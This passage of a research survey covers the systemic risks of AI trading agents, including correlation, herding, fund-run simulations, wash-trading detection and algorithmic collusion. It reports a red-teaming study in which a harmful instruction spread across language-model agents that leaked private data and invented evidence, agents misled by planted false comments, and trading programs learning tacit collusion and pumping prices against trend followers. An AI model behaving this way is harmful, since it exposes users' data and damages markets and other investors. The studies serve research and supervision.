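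Counting every shared item equally is a strong assumption. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) scores three kinds of dependence separately: how varied the agents' models and data are, how far the agents react to similar signals at similar speeds, and how much they rely on common suppliers such as cloud platforms. Two agents with different models can still be tightly linked if both sell when the same volatility figure crosses the same level. A supervisor can't identify any of these dependencies from trade records and would have to ask the firms about them.

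### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose N agents place orders that vary equally in size, with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average order is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

If n agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

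When the orders of 1,000 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average order varies about as much as the average order of 2 independent agents. If each agent's net daily order has a standard deviation of 100 shares, the combined order of 1,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of about 3,200 shares, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the combined order is about 71,000 shares.

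As the number of agents grows, their effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. A million agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as two, while 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as ten. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly shows mathematically that when agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents use it.

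These formulas need an estimate of r. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Buying an underpriced share helps to correct its price, so they removed the part of each response that the gap explained and compared the rest. They estimated that the average of an unlimited number of such models would still have about half the variance of a single model (0.010 against 0.021), which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

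Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The sample is small, with only 21 pairs from seven models, and the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in six of them.

### A simulation of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses this estimate in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. The agents follow fixed rules, but the correlation of their views comes from real language models. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all its results come from the simulation. Kohli developed the software with help from Claude and has released the code.

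Each simulated day has four steps:

1. Every agent forms a view of 20 assets. Part of the view is common to all model providers, part belongs to the agent's own provider and part is specific to the client. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent shifts the portfolio a little towards the assets it favours. Clients are more likely to talk after a large market move.
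3. The agents check risk. Half of them use a volatility target, which reduces holdings when prices become too changeable. Thirty percent use a drawdown control, which halves holdings once a client's account is 15% below its peak.
4. The agents trade at once, and their combined orders move prices.

If a client's volatility target is 12% and the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 16%, the agent keeps only 12/16 of the holdings and sells the other quarter. All the agents estimate volatility with the same method and data, so those with similar targets sell on the same day.

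Kohli took the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022 and reshuffled them in blocks averaging 20 days, to preserve runs of calm and turbulent trading. Price impact follows a square-root formula, in which four times as much selling moves the price twice as far, and the effect fades by 5% a day. The simulated portfolios turn over about once a year, compared with 75% a year for real households. The baseline assumes that the agents hold 5% of the market, since nobody has measured the real share.

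The correlation between two agents' views is, on average,

$$r=(1-h)\,\bigl[\rho+(1-\rho)H\bigr]$$

Here h is the share of variation that is specific to the client, ρ is the share of the rest that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli set H at 0.66, based on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider accounted for 80.5% of use. With ρ at 0.48 and h at 0.4, r is 0.49 and the effective number is about 2.0. Basing H on providers' shares of business spending instead raises the effective number to 2.7, and even an unlimited number of tiny providers would raise it only to 3.5.

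The weakest input is h, for which the paper gives no measurement. If h were 0.8, the effective number would be about 6. Chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models trading agents run on.

### Crowding in single shares and selling across the market

Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall in the whole market caused by the agents that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the fall caused by older robo-advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client monthly, on staggered dates. This ratio is uncertain because it comes from three runs at each market share, and at 5% it was 1.82 ± 0.79.

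Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

In the simulation, a dominant provider did not make market-wide selling worse, although an effective number of 2 is a reason to expect that it would. Agents with strong views caused smaller falls when they all used one provider (1.44%) than when their views were independent (2.05%).

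Agents' views mostly lead them to move money between assets. An agent that favours one share buys it and sells another, so a shared view makes many agents crowd into the same shares without much market-wide selling. Market-wide selling occurs when the risk rules make agents reduce their total holdings together. Kohli therefore concludes that model concentration drives crowding in individual securities, while synchronised automation drives market-wide selling.

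The smaller falls with one provider probably result from the model's square-root formula, under which later sales move the price less when trading is crowded. If an asset has no outstanding orders, selling 100 units moves its price by √100, or 10. If agents have already sold 900, selling another 100 adds only √1,000 − √900, or 1.6. With a linear formula, the advantage of a single provider was too small to distinguish from zero.

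The evidence that provider concentration causes crowding is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. When agents held stronger views, the largest five-day moves in individual assets rose from 3.9% to 4.85%, while market-wide falls hardly changed, which supports the distinction between the two risks. But the providers' models had so much in common that spreading clients across more providers reduced the moves of assets relative to each other by only 1% in the baseline and 5% among agents with strong views, give or take three points in each case.

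Concentration mattered far more when something went wrong at one provider. Kohli made the agents' views falsely pessimistic for five days, as a corrupted data source might. The market fell by 1.05% when the error hit a provider with 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when it hit one of ten equal providers. An error that reached every provider caused a fall of about 1.2%, regardless of how the agents were divided among providers.

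Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of almost 40%. In 2008 and 2022 they didn't deepen the final low, because they had sold early and begun buying again before it. The replays assume that, apart from the price impact built into the model, everyone else would have traded exactly as they actually did at the time.

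### A fragility index and its test

A supervisor couldn't run this simulation on the real market, because clients' portfolios and risk settings are private. Kohli proposes an index that needs only public prices, an estimate of price impact and the agents' combined orders:

$$FI=\frac{Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{sd}(q)}}{1-\kappa}$$

Here q is the agents' combined net order each day as a fraction of normal trading volume, with standard deviation sd(q). Y measures price impact, and σ is the market's daily volatility. The loop gain κ is the price fall per unit the agents sell, multiplied by the amount they sell per unit of price fall. It plays the same role as the largest eigenvalue in the forced-selling models. If Y is 1, σ is 1% and sd(q) is 0.04, the index is 0.2% without feedback and 0.4% with a loop gain of 0.5.

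To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen settings and ran each for five years. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict market falls in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80. The table gives R², the share of the variation in market falls that each measure predicted. A negative value means the measure predicted worse than always guessing the average.

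| Measure | R² in the 80 test economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' combined orders | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation of agents' orders | 0.01 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

The index was typically wrong by 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median fall of 0.87%. It would help a supervisor rank markets by risk but would be a poor basis for setting a precise limit.

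The test is out of sample only in a narrow sense, because all 240 economies came from the same simulator and the index contains the same square-root formula that set their prices. The result shows that the index can recover a relationship built into the simulation. Testing whether real markets have that relationship would require data on real agents' orders.

The loop gain added nothing, so the feedback that would make the index a measure of contagion was too weak to matter in these economies. The correlation of agents' orders determines the effective number, but it was nearly useless too. A population with a low effective number can do little damage if its orders are small or offset each other across assets.

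### Remedies that worked in the simulation

Kohli compared each remedy with a baseline that had the same clients, views and underlying returns, so only the remedy differed.

| Remedy | Change in market-wide falls | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| More client-specific views | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
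| Strong random noise in agents' views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Varied settings for risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' trading during stress | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Last three combined | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The remedies that changed how agents trade worked, unlike those that made their opinions more diverse. Random noise made clients worse off because agents kept trading on it and paying the costs. The cap limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two remedies, which usually prevented the rush of orders that would trigger it.

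The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the targets and other settings cut the falls by 65%. Slower trading cut them by only 19%, because a turbulent market sends every agent the same signal and trading slowly doesn't change it. When every agent used a drawdown control, slower trading cut the falls by 34%. Varying the settings made no clear difference, because clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss on different days.

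The combined remedy reduced the falls by 59 to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions about factors such as price impact and trading volume. In these tests, the gain in clients' returns was never distinguishable from zero.

Kohli also tested what happens when other traders withdraw more sharply in a crisis, so that each order can move prices up to three times as far as usual. One of the three baseline economies collapsed, with price falls that grew without limit, while the three with the combined remedy stayed stable. The mild falls in the original baseline may therefore depend heavily on the assumption that someone always remains to trade with, yet liquidity did disappear in the Flash Crash.

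### Measuring correlation without seeing clients' trades

No single platform can see how strongly all agents' trades are correlated, and platforms can't freely share clients' records. Kohli points out that a supervisor needs only a total. Each platform rescales every client's daily net order to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then adds the results. If S is the total across all platforms, then

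$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{\text{average of } S^2}$$

For 1,000 independent clients, the average of S² is 1,000 and the effective number of clients is also 1,000. If each pair of clients has a correlation of 0.5, the average rises to 500,500 and the effective number falls to about 2.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, would let the platforms combine their totals without revealing them to each other or to the supervisor. The platforms would also use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody could tell from the result whether a particular client was included. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting tested, the typical error in the effective number was 0.2%.

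Using the noisy total to trigger the cap on trading was harder. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, noise triggered the cap on an extra 23.4% of days, but with ten million clients there were no extra days. The method also assumes that platforms report honestly and know which of their clients use an agent. Robinhood's separate agent accounts might make those clients easy to identify, but the total would miss an agent that trades through an ordinary account.

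### Learning agents that ran together and language models that split

Agents can also withdraw money at the same time even if they share no provider or risk rule. In the European Central Bank (ECB) working paper *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether AI investors would do this with a mutual fund. They summarised the work in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The views in the working paper are their own and not necessarily the ECB's.

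The simulated fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 choose whether to redeem now for 1 or stay. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

$$2\theta\,\frac{50-1.25W}{50-W}$$

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments. At a θ of 0.55, an investor who stays gets 1.10 if nobody redeems but only 0.72 if the other 29 do. Staying is therefore best if fewer than 14 others redeem, and redeeming is best otherwise. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

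Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning agents, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. Each agent keeps a score for redeeming and a score for staying at each level of θ, and usually picks the action with the higher score. After each round, the new score for the chosen action is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the payoff. After 500,000 rounds, all 30 agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

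In a second version, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same, but the agents now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85, even though staying was better for them above 0.77. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent's score for staying is 1.6, its correct value when nobody redeems. Five defaults in a row would cut the score to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming always pays. The agent then redeems except in occasional random experiments, so it has little chance to discover its mistake. These agents coordinated on an outcome that left them worse off, unlike Q-learning programs in other studies, which learned to collude for profit.

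These agents shared a learning method, its settings and a training environment, but they had no common supplier and each had its own scores. An analyst who drew edges only to model providers would have found no links between them.

The language-model agents were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They made the same choice when θ was very low or very high. In between, they split, because some expected the others to stay, some expected them to play safe and some assumed an even chance of either. The risk of default hardly affected their choices, since they calculated the average payoff correctly.

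Anand and colleagues then gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ. The copies had reasoned differently when given identical information, but in the case the researchers examined in detail, all 30 now reasoned in the same way. Each expected the others to redeem if their estimates were below some cutoff, and concluded that it should do the same. Because their estimates differed, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed.

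The experiments tested one language model on a single decision about a fund, with no market price that the agents could move. Anand and colleagues still recommend that supervisors collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how firms train them. These data would supply part of the network's missing layer.

### How well the herding warning holds up

Central banks and other supervisors have warned that shared models could make traders herd. Ross and colleagues provide the best case for this warning. They put language-model agents into a simulated market for one asset, together with traders who placed random orders. When the agents had accurate information, they still acted alike, but they were right, and adding more of them brought the price closer to fair value.

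All the agents then received eight comments each round falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price towards fair value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding more agents didn't help, because each new one read the same comments.

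The test was severe because the agents read comments with instructions to trade on the lower value and could not find out from the market who was right. The comparison was with random traders, so it doesn't show whether people reading the same comments would have done better.

The split among the DeepSeek copies is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems, because copies can disagree and still produce a large common shift towards selling. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removed much of the variation that divided the copies in the fund experiment. A large market does the same averaging. Suppose bad news raises each copy's chance of selling from 40% to 60%, and the copies otherwise decide independently. Out of 1,000 copies, the number selling rises from about 400 to about 600, and chance typically changes either figure by only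 about 15.

Kohli's results are a more serious challenge to the warning, because they distinguish between traders acting alike and traders selling the whole market. Using the same model isn't enough to cause a market-wide fall if its users mostly swap one stock for another. The warning is therefore most convincing for shared errors and risk rules. None of these studies observed language-model agents herding with real money.

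Using more providers, the usual remedy, limits the damage from a fault at one provider but otherwise has little support. Ross and colleagues found that models from different developers still behave alike, and in Kohli's simulation extra providers left market-wide selling unchanged. In the two-layer network, a supervisor should probably give more weight to risk rules than to model providers, and record the rules' settings as well as their names. B and C would be much less closely linked if one reduced its holdings at a volatility of 12% and the other at 18%.

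### Messages between agents

Messages between agents create another kind of edge, which runs from sender to receiver. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 language-model agents. Each agent acted for a person and could post in a forum, send private messages and trade goods.

In one test, researchers sent a harmful instruction to a single agent. It spread to all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data and passed the instruction on. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. The person behind an attack was hard to trace because each agent could see only its own conversations.

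A few agents resisted, some by posting warnings without being specifically told to, and others by later repeating the same language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research calls these early signs of defence but gives no success rates for the platform as a whole.

Whether a harmful message spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent contacts and how many of those obey. If each contacts three others and 20% obey, then on average each affected agent affects 0.6 more, and the message dies out after affecting about 2.5 agents, including the first. If 50% obey, each affects 1.5 more on average and the message spreads. In the test on six agents, each passed the message to one other and all obeyed, so each affected one more. The safeguards that Microsoft Research suggests, such as limits on forwarding and quarantine for suspicious messages, reduce the number of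 agents each one affects or stop the chain early.

These results apply only partly to trading. Fixed-rule programs and Q-learning agents don't follow written instructions from strangers. Traders on an anonymous exchange interact through orders, not messages. The agents on the test platform could spread the instruction only because they had tools for finding and contacting others. The danger is greater inside a firm that splits research, risk checks and trading between several language-model agents, because those agents must read each other's output.

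Many trading agents can also pick up harmful text directly from a shared source, without passing it to each other. The hydrologist's platform reads Reddit and Twitter, so a single false post could reach every agent built in the same way. The network would then be a star with the post at its center instead of a chain, and limits on forwarding wouldn't help. An investigator would need records of what each agent had read before it traded to find the source, and neither the US audit trail nor EU transaction reports contain them.

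## Detecting manipulation and collusion

Traders who manipulate a market together often leave traces in its transaction network. They may pass the same shares around in a cycle, trade mostly with one another or draw their money from one account. Wash trades between accounts that share an owner or act together make a market look busier than it is, and can leave all of these traces.

### A ring on Polymarket

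*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies every trade on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. Wash trading was attractive on the platform because users could open many wallets without proving who they were and paid no trading fees. Many also expected Polymarket to create its own cryptocurrency and give some of it to active traders, so extra volume might later be worth money.

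Each Polymarket contract has Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If one wallet buys a Yes share for 1.7 cents and another buys the matching No share for 98.3 cents, together they pay $1 and get $1 back whatever happens.

On 16 November 2024, two wallets named MAY20 and MAY175 did this with 7,291 shares in a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. MAY175 then sold its No shares to a third wallet, MAY176, and bought them back. The two wallets made 90 such trades in half an hour, while everyone else in the market made two. The 90 trades added about 656,000 shares to the volume, but the three wallets needed only about $14,500 between them.

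Then an outsider's order matched one that MAY176 had meant for MAY175, so both wallets ended up holding "No" shares. MAY175 closed its position by trading with MAY20, and MAY176 later sold to other traders.

Interruptions like this and deliberate variations are both problems for methods that look for closed cycles. In another market, 16 wallets passed 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades that began with a purchase from outsiders and ended with a sale to outsiders. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses a narrow rule that flags a trade if a wallet trades with itself or if the same two wallets swap roles within 128 blockchain blocks (about four minutes). The rule could catch MAY175 and MAY176 but would miss most of the chain, so the paper treats its result as a lower bound.

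Shared funding is separate evidence that wallets are related. Sirolly and colleagues traced the MAY wallets' money to a wallet called "fengchu", which sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The network that grew from fengchu had 1,028 wallets, which traded 792 million shares, almost all with each other, and together lost only $511. Shared funding is weaker evidence when the money comes from a large crypto exchange, because one exchange pays out to many unrelated customers.

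### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

The MAY wallets quickly closed the positions they opened, as lawful market makers also do. But a market maker trades with all kinds of traders, while members of a ring trade mainly with other wallets that also keep closing their positions. Sirolly and colleagues turned this difference into a score in three steps.

1. Each wallet gets an initial score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Reducing a position by 99.5% counts as closing it, so a wallet can't escape by keeping a few shares.
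2. The wallet's score then becomes the average of its initial score and its partners' scores, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle.
3. A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which the method sets separately for each market.

The scores settle at the solution of

$$x_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(x_i^{(0)}+\sum_j b_{ij}\,x_j\right)$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is wallet i's initial score and $b_{ij}$ is the share of its volume that it traded with wallet j.

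Suppose three ring members do 98% of their trading with each other and 2% with the customers of a market maker, M. The ring members and M always close their positions. The customers buy and hold, and make nearly all their trades with M.

| | Initial score | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ring member | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| M | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
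| Each customer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ring members and M start with the same score, but M's customers lower its score while the ring members keep each other's scores high.

For each market, the method chooses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that gives the lowest spillover, which is the share of the flagged wallets' trading that is with wallets outside the group. If the flagged wallets trade 970 shares among themselves and 30 with others, the spillover is 3%. If no threshold gives a spillover of 10% or less, the method reports no wash trading in that market.

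In the Pennsylvania market, about a third of the 453 wallets began with a score of at least 0.9. After three rounds, only five wallets had a score that high and had traded with another wallet that did. Three of the five were the MAY wallets, which accounted for 57% of the shares traded.

The method suits Polymarket because many of its users buy shares and hold them until the event is decided. In a futures market, a high-frequency trader could score close to 1 without colluding with anyone if it ends every day with no position and trades mostly with day traders who do the same.

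### How much of the volume was fake

Sirolly and colleagues classed 24.2% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket as likely wash trading. The weekly proportion peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, dropped below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the proportion was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

These proportions are based on the number of contracts traded, not their dollar value. A wash trader can create volume cheaply by trading contracts priced at a fraction of a cent. One market on a Romanian presidential candidate had the fifth-highest volume in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million contracts, but they cost only $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of that volume.

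The total also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 for every market would flag 18.0% of the volume, and 0.9 would flag 29.2%. Sirolly and colleagues chose some of the settings because they worked well on example markets, where diagrams of the trades showed obviously abnormal clusters. This is a reasonable way to tune a method without labels, but those clusters can't also serve as an independent test of it.

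Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades on Polymarket to test the results against. The researchers call their figures estimates, not definitive findings (Fortune, 2025), but they did find indirect support. The scores ignore prices and the time between trades, yet 44% of the high-scoring wallets that closed positions typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. The method also found almost no wash trading before June 2024, even with a threshold of 0.8. If it often mistook ordinary trading for wash trading, it would probably have flagged more in those months.

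The study also compared the results with clusters of wallets that its authors had identified from transfers, names and trading records. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the fengchu network but none of the trading by a cluster around a wallet called "monasa", which passed 12,000 shares back and forth 280 times. Because it always kept at least 3,000 shares, it didn't count as closing its position, and a ring that knows this rule can evade detection in the same way.

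The comparison with known clusters mainly shows how many wash trades the method misses, and is much less informative about how many honest traders it flags.

An older method, by Victor and Weintraud, searches for groups of trades that leave each trader's position almost unchanged. Sirolly and colleagues ran a version of it on the same data as their new method. The new method flagged 80.5% of the volume that the older one flagged, while the older one flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the new one did. The new method may find more wash trading or raise more false alarms, but the large clusters that only it flagged suggest that much of the gap is real wash trading.

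The estimates for the biggest markets are harder to accept. The method found no wash trading in the two main contracts on the 2024 US presidential election, because no threshold met the spillover limit. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume on the presidential market. Reporting zero whenever no threshold meets the limit reduces the risk of false accusations, but it also means that a zero isn't evidence that a market has no wash trading.

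None of these figures measures AI trading, since a wallet address doesn't show whether a person or a program placed an order. Fixed-rule programs probably control the wallets that swap the same shares about every 20 seconds.

### From spectral analysis to graph neural networks

Researchers were looking for misconduct in transaction networks long before Polymarket existed. *Network and eigenvalue analysis of financial transaction networks* (2009), by Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, covers a year of transactions between practically all of Austria's major financial players. Jiang and Zhou report that the network had 423 accounts and that a method based on random matrices singled out an account involved in financial misconduct.

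The usual form of this method, called spectral analysis, starts with the correlations between accounts' flows of money over time. An analyst calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which measures the strength of one pattern of joint movement. Even unrelated accounts produce some large eigenvalues by chance. For N unrelated accounts observed over T periods, random matrix theory gives an approximate upper limit:

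$$\lambda_{\max}=\left(1+\sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

With 100 accounts and 400 days, the limit is 2.25. If ten of the accounts had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they would produce an eigenvalue of about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, far above the limit. Those ten would have the largest weights in the matching eigenvector, but the analyst would still have to find out why they moved together. The Austrian case shows that this approach can lead to a real offender, but one success is not enough to estimate an error rate. The accounts in that case also belonged to financial players rather than known trading programs.

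A graph neural network also combines information about an account with information about its partners, but it learns how to do so from examples. Each account starts with a list of measurements, $h_i$, such as how often it cancels orders or closes positions. A layer of the network replaces the list with

$$h_i'=f\left(W_1h_i+W_2\sum_j b_{ij}\,h_j\right)$$

The weights in $W_1$ apply to the account itself and those in $W_2$ to its partners, while $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A second layer adds information from the partners' partners, and a final step turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program adjusts the weights until known manipulators get high scores and other accounts get low ones. The Polymarket method is similar, but both its weights are fixed at one half, so it needs no labelled examples.

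The main difficulty is getting reliable labels. If a researcher labels wash traders by searching for closed cycles, a neural network will learn to imitate that search and may miss any trading chains that the search misses. Its test results could still look excellent because the test labels have the same gaps. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies, so the field lacks reliable labels rather than methods.

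Kang et al. (2024), in *Spoofing Transaction Detection with Group Perceptual Enhanced Graph Neural Network*, tested a graph neural network on data from a commodity futures exchange. They report that it found more cases of spoofing than rival methods, with "relatively high precision". Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct.

*Fraud Detection in Cryptocurrency Markets with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested graph models on real pump-and-dump schemes from 2017 to 2021, in which a group drives up an asset's price and then sells to latecomers. The researchers assumed that a supervisor could see only prices and overall trading activity, so the nodes were cryptocurrencies and the edges were based on how their markets moved. The graph models scored higher than decision-tree methods on a measure that combines precision with the share of schemes found, and the best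 model learned the edges itself. A supervisor could use such a model to decide which currency to investigate, but not which accounts.

*Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (2026) reports clearer error figures for a graph search that doesn't use a neural network. It examined trades in NFTs, which are unique digital tokens, and checked suspects against a list of wash traders identified by NFT communities. Only 55.61% of the suspects found by an earlier method were on the list. The new search narrowed the suspects to a core group with unusually dense flows between its members, and 98.98% of that group were on the list. That precision is high, but precision often rises when a search keeps only the most obvious suspects, and it doesn't measure how many manipulators the search missed.

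The best labels come from enforcement cases. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on 18 days of index-options manipulation documented by a regulator in Mumbai and on more than 1,000 alleged pump-and-dump episodes in thinly traded US shares. The detector flagged all the documented days that the researchers held out for testing. On the US cases, it ranked a day of alleged manipulation above an ordinary day 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). It analyzes price movements and doesn't use a network. The researchers leave graph-based detection and a procedure for sorting out false alarms to future work.

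### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent accounts than guilty ones if manipulators are rare. Suppose 100 of a market's 100,000 accounts belong to manipulators. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 guilty accounts and 999 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 manipulators | 95 | 5 |
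| 99,900 innocent accounts | 999 | 98,901 |

The detector flags 1,094 accounts, and only 95 of them, or 8.7%, are guilty. In general, if p is the share of manipulators, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of innocent accounts it flags, the precision is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

For half of the flagged accounts to be guilty, the false positive rate, f, would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.1%. Few studies have enough confirmed innocent accounts to measure such a low rate.

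The same detector would do much better where manipulation is common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts were manipulators, it would flag 9,500 guilty accounts and 900 innocent ones, a precision of 91%. A method that works well on a cryptocurrency platform full of wash trading could produce mostly false alarms on a closely policed stock exchange, even with the same error rates.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the original example, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 90 guilty accounts and 10 innocent ones. But if 500 of the 999 innocent accounts belonged to market makers whose ordinary behaviour triggers both tests, about 505 innocent accounts would remain, and only 15% of the accounts still flagged would be guilty. Shared funding is a useful second test for accounts that trade in a circle, because market making doesn't explain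 it.

A second check can eliminate most of the cases flagged by an initial screen. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) first used price and volume data to find 3,264 possible cases of wash trading in meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. Detailed transaction records gave strong evidence for only 1,014 of them (31%). Some of the others may still have been wash trades that the second check missed.

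Testing every pair among 100,000 accounts would mean about five billion tests, which would require a very strict significance threshold, such as one set by the Bonferroni correction. Searching for groups is more promising because a large group of unrelated accounts is unlikely to trade only among themselves by chance. *Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025) applies this approach to insider trading, where few labelled cases are available. It flags groups whose trades appear coordinated, using 2.9 million trades that company insiders reported to the SEC. Those insiders are people rather than autonomous agents, and a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of an offence.

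### Learning to collude through prices

All these methods detect collusion only if the conspirators trade with each other, share money or act together in some visible way. Reinforcement-learning programs may collude without doing any of this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several of these programs have private information about an asset's value. The programs earn more than they would by competing, without any agreement, communication or intention to collude.

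When several traders know that an asset is underpriced, each wants to buy it before the price rises, but their combined buying quickly pushes up the price and reduces everyone's profit. A cartel would tell its members to buy less. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that trading programs learned this restraint in two ways, depending on how much random trading, or noise, there was in the market.

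When there was little noise, the trading programs learned price-trigger strategies. Suppose two programs each earn 10 a round if both trade cautiously and 6 if both trade aggressively. If only one is aggressive, it earns 13 and the other earns 4. In a single round, each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. But aggressive trading also moves the price. If each program has learned to respond to an unusual price by trading aggressively for the next two rounds, a program that abandons caution gains 3 once and then loses 4 in each of those two rounds, so it does better by staying cautious. Neither program needs any information about the other, even that it exists, because each can respond to the price alone.

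At intermediate levels of noise, the programs didn't collude. A likely reason is that random trading moves the price too often for price changes to show which program has stopped cooperating.

When noise was high, collusion returned for a different reason. After unlucky losses, the programs stopped trading aggressively and seldom tried it again. Suppose that, against an aggressive rival, aggressive trading earns 6 on average and cautious trading earns 4, but an aggressive trader loses 14 in a bad round. If each new result has a weight of 10%, two bad rounds in a row cut the program's score for aggressive trading from 6 to 4.0 and then to 2.2. The program then chooses caution, although aggressive trading is still the better choice. If its rival makes the same mistake, both earn 10. The Q-learning investors in the European Central Bank experiment developed a similar bias after runs of defaults,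 but it left them worse off.

Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

### Pumping prices for trend followers

Those programs reacted to past results without planning ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three researchers, studies programs that anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. The market in the paper also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited resources.

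Goldstein reports that the planning programs learned to exaggerate price movements. Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from 100 to 102. The programs buy at an average of 101 and push the price to 103. This attracts the trend followers, who push it to 106 while the programs sell to them at an average of 105. The price then returns to 102. The programs have earned 4 a share, and the followers have lost 3 on each share they bought from them. (The numbers are invented, but the simulated prices followed the same path.)

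The scheme depends on timing, because a program that sells as soon as the price reaches 103 may stop the rise before the others can profit. In the simulation, the programs learned to buy together and sell together without exchanging messages. This made prices more volatile and took money from the followers, so it is more dangerous for the market as a whole than cautious trading.

### Why a network can miss collusion

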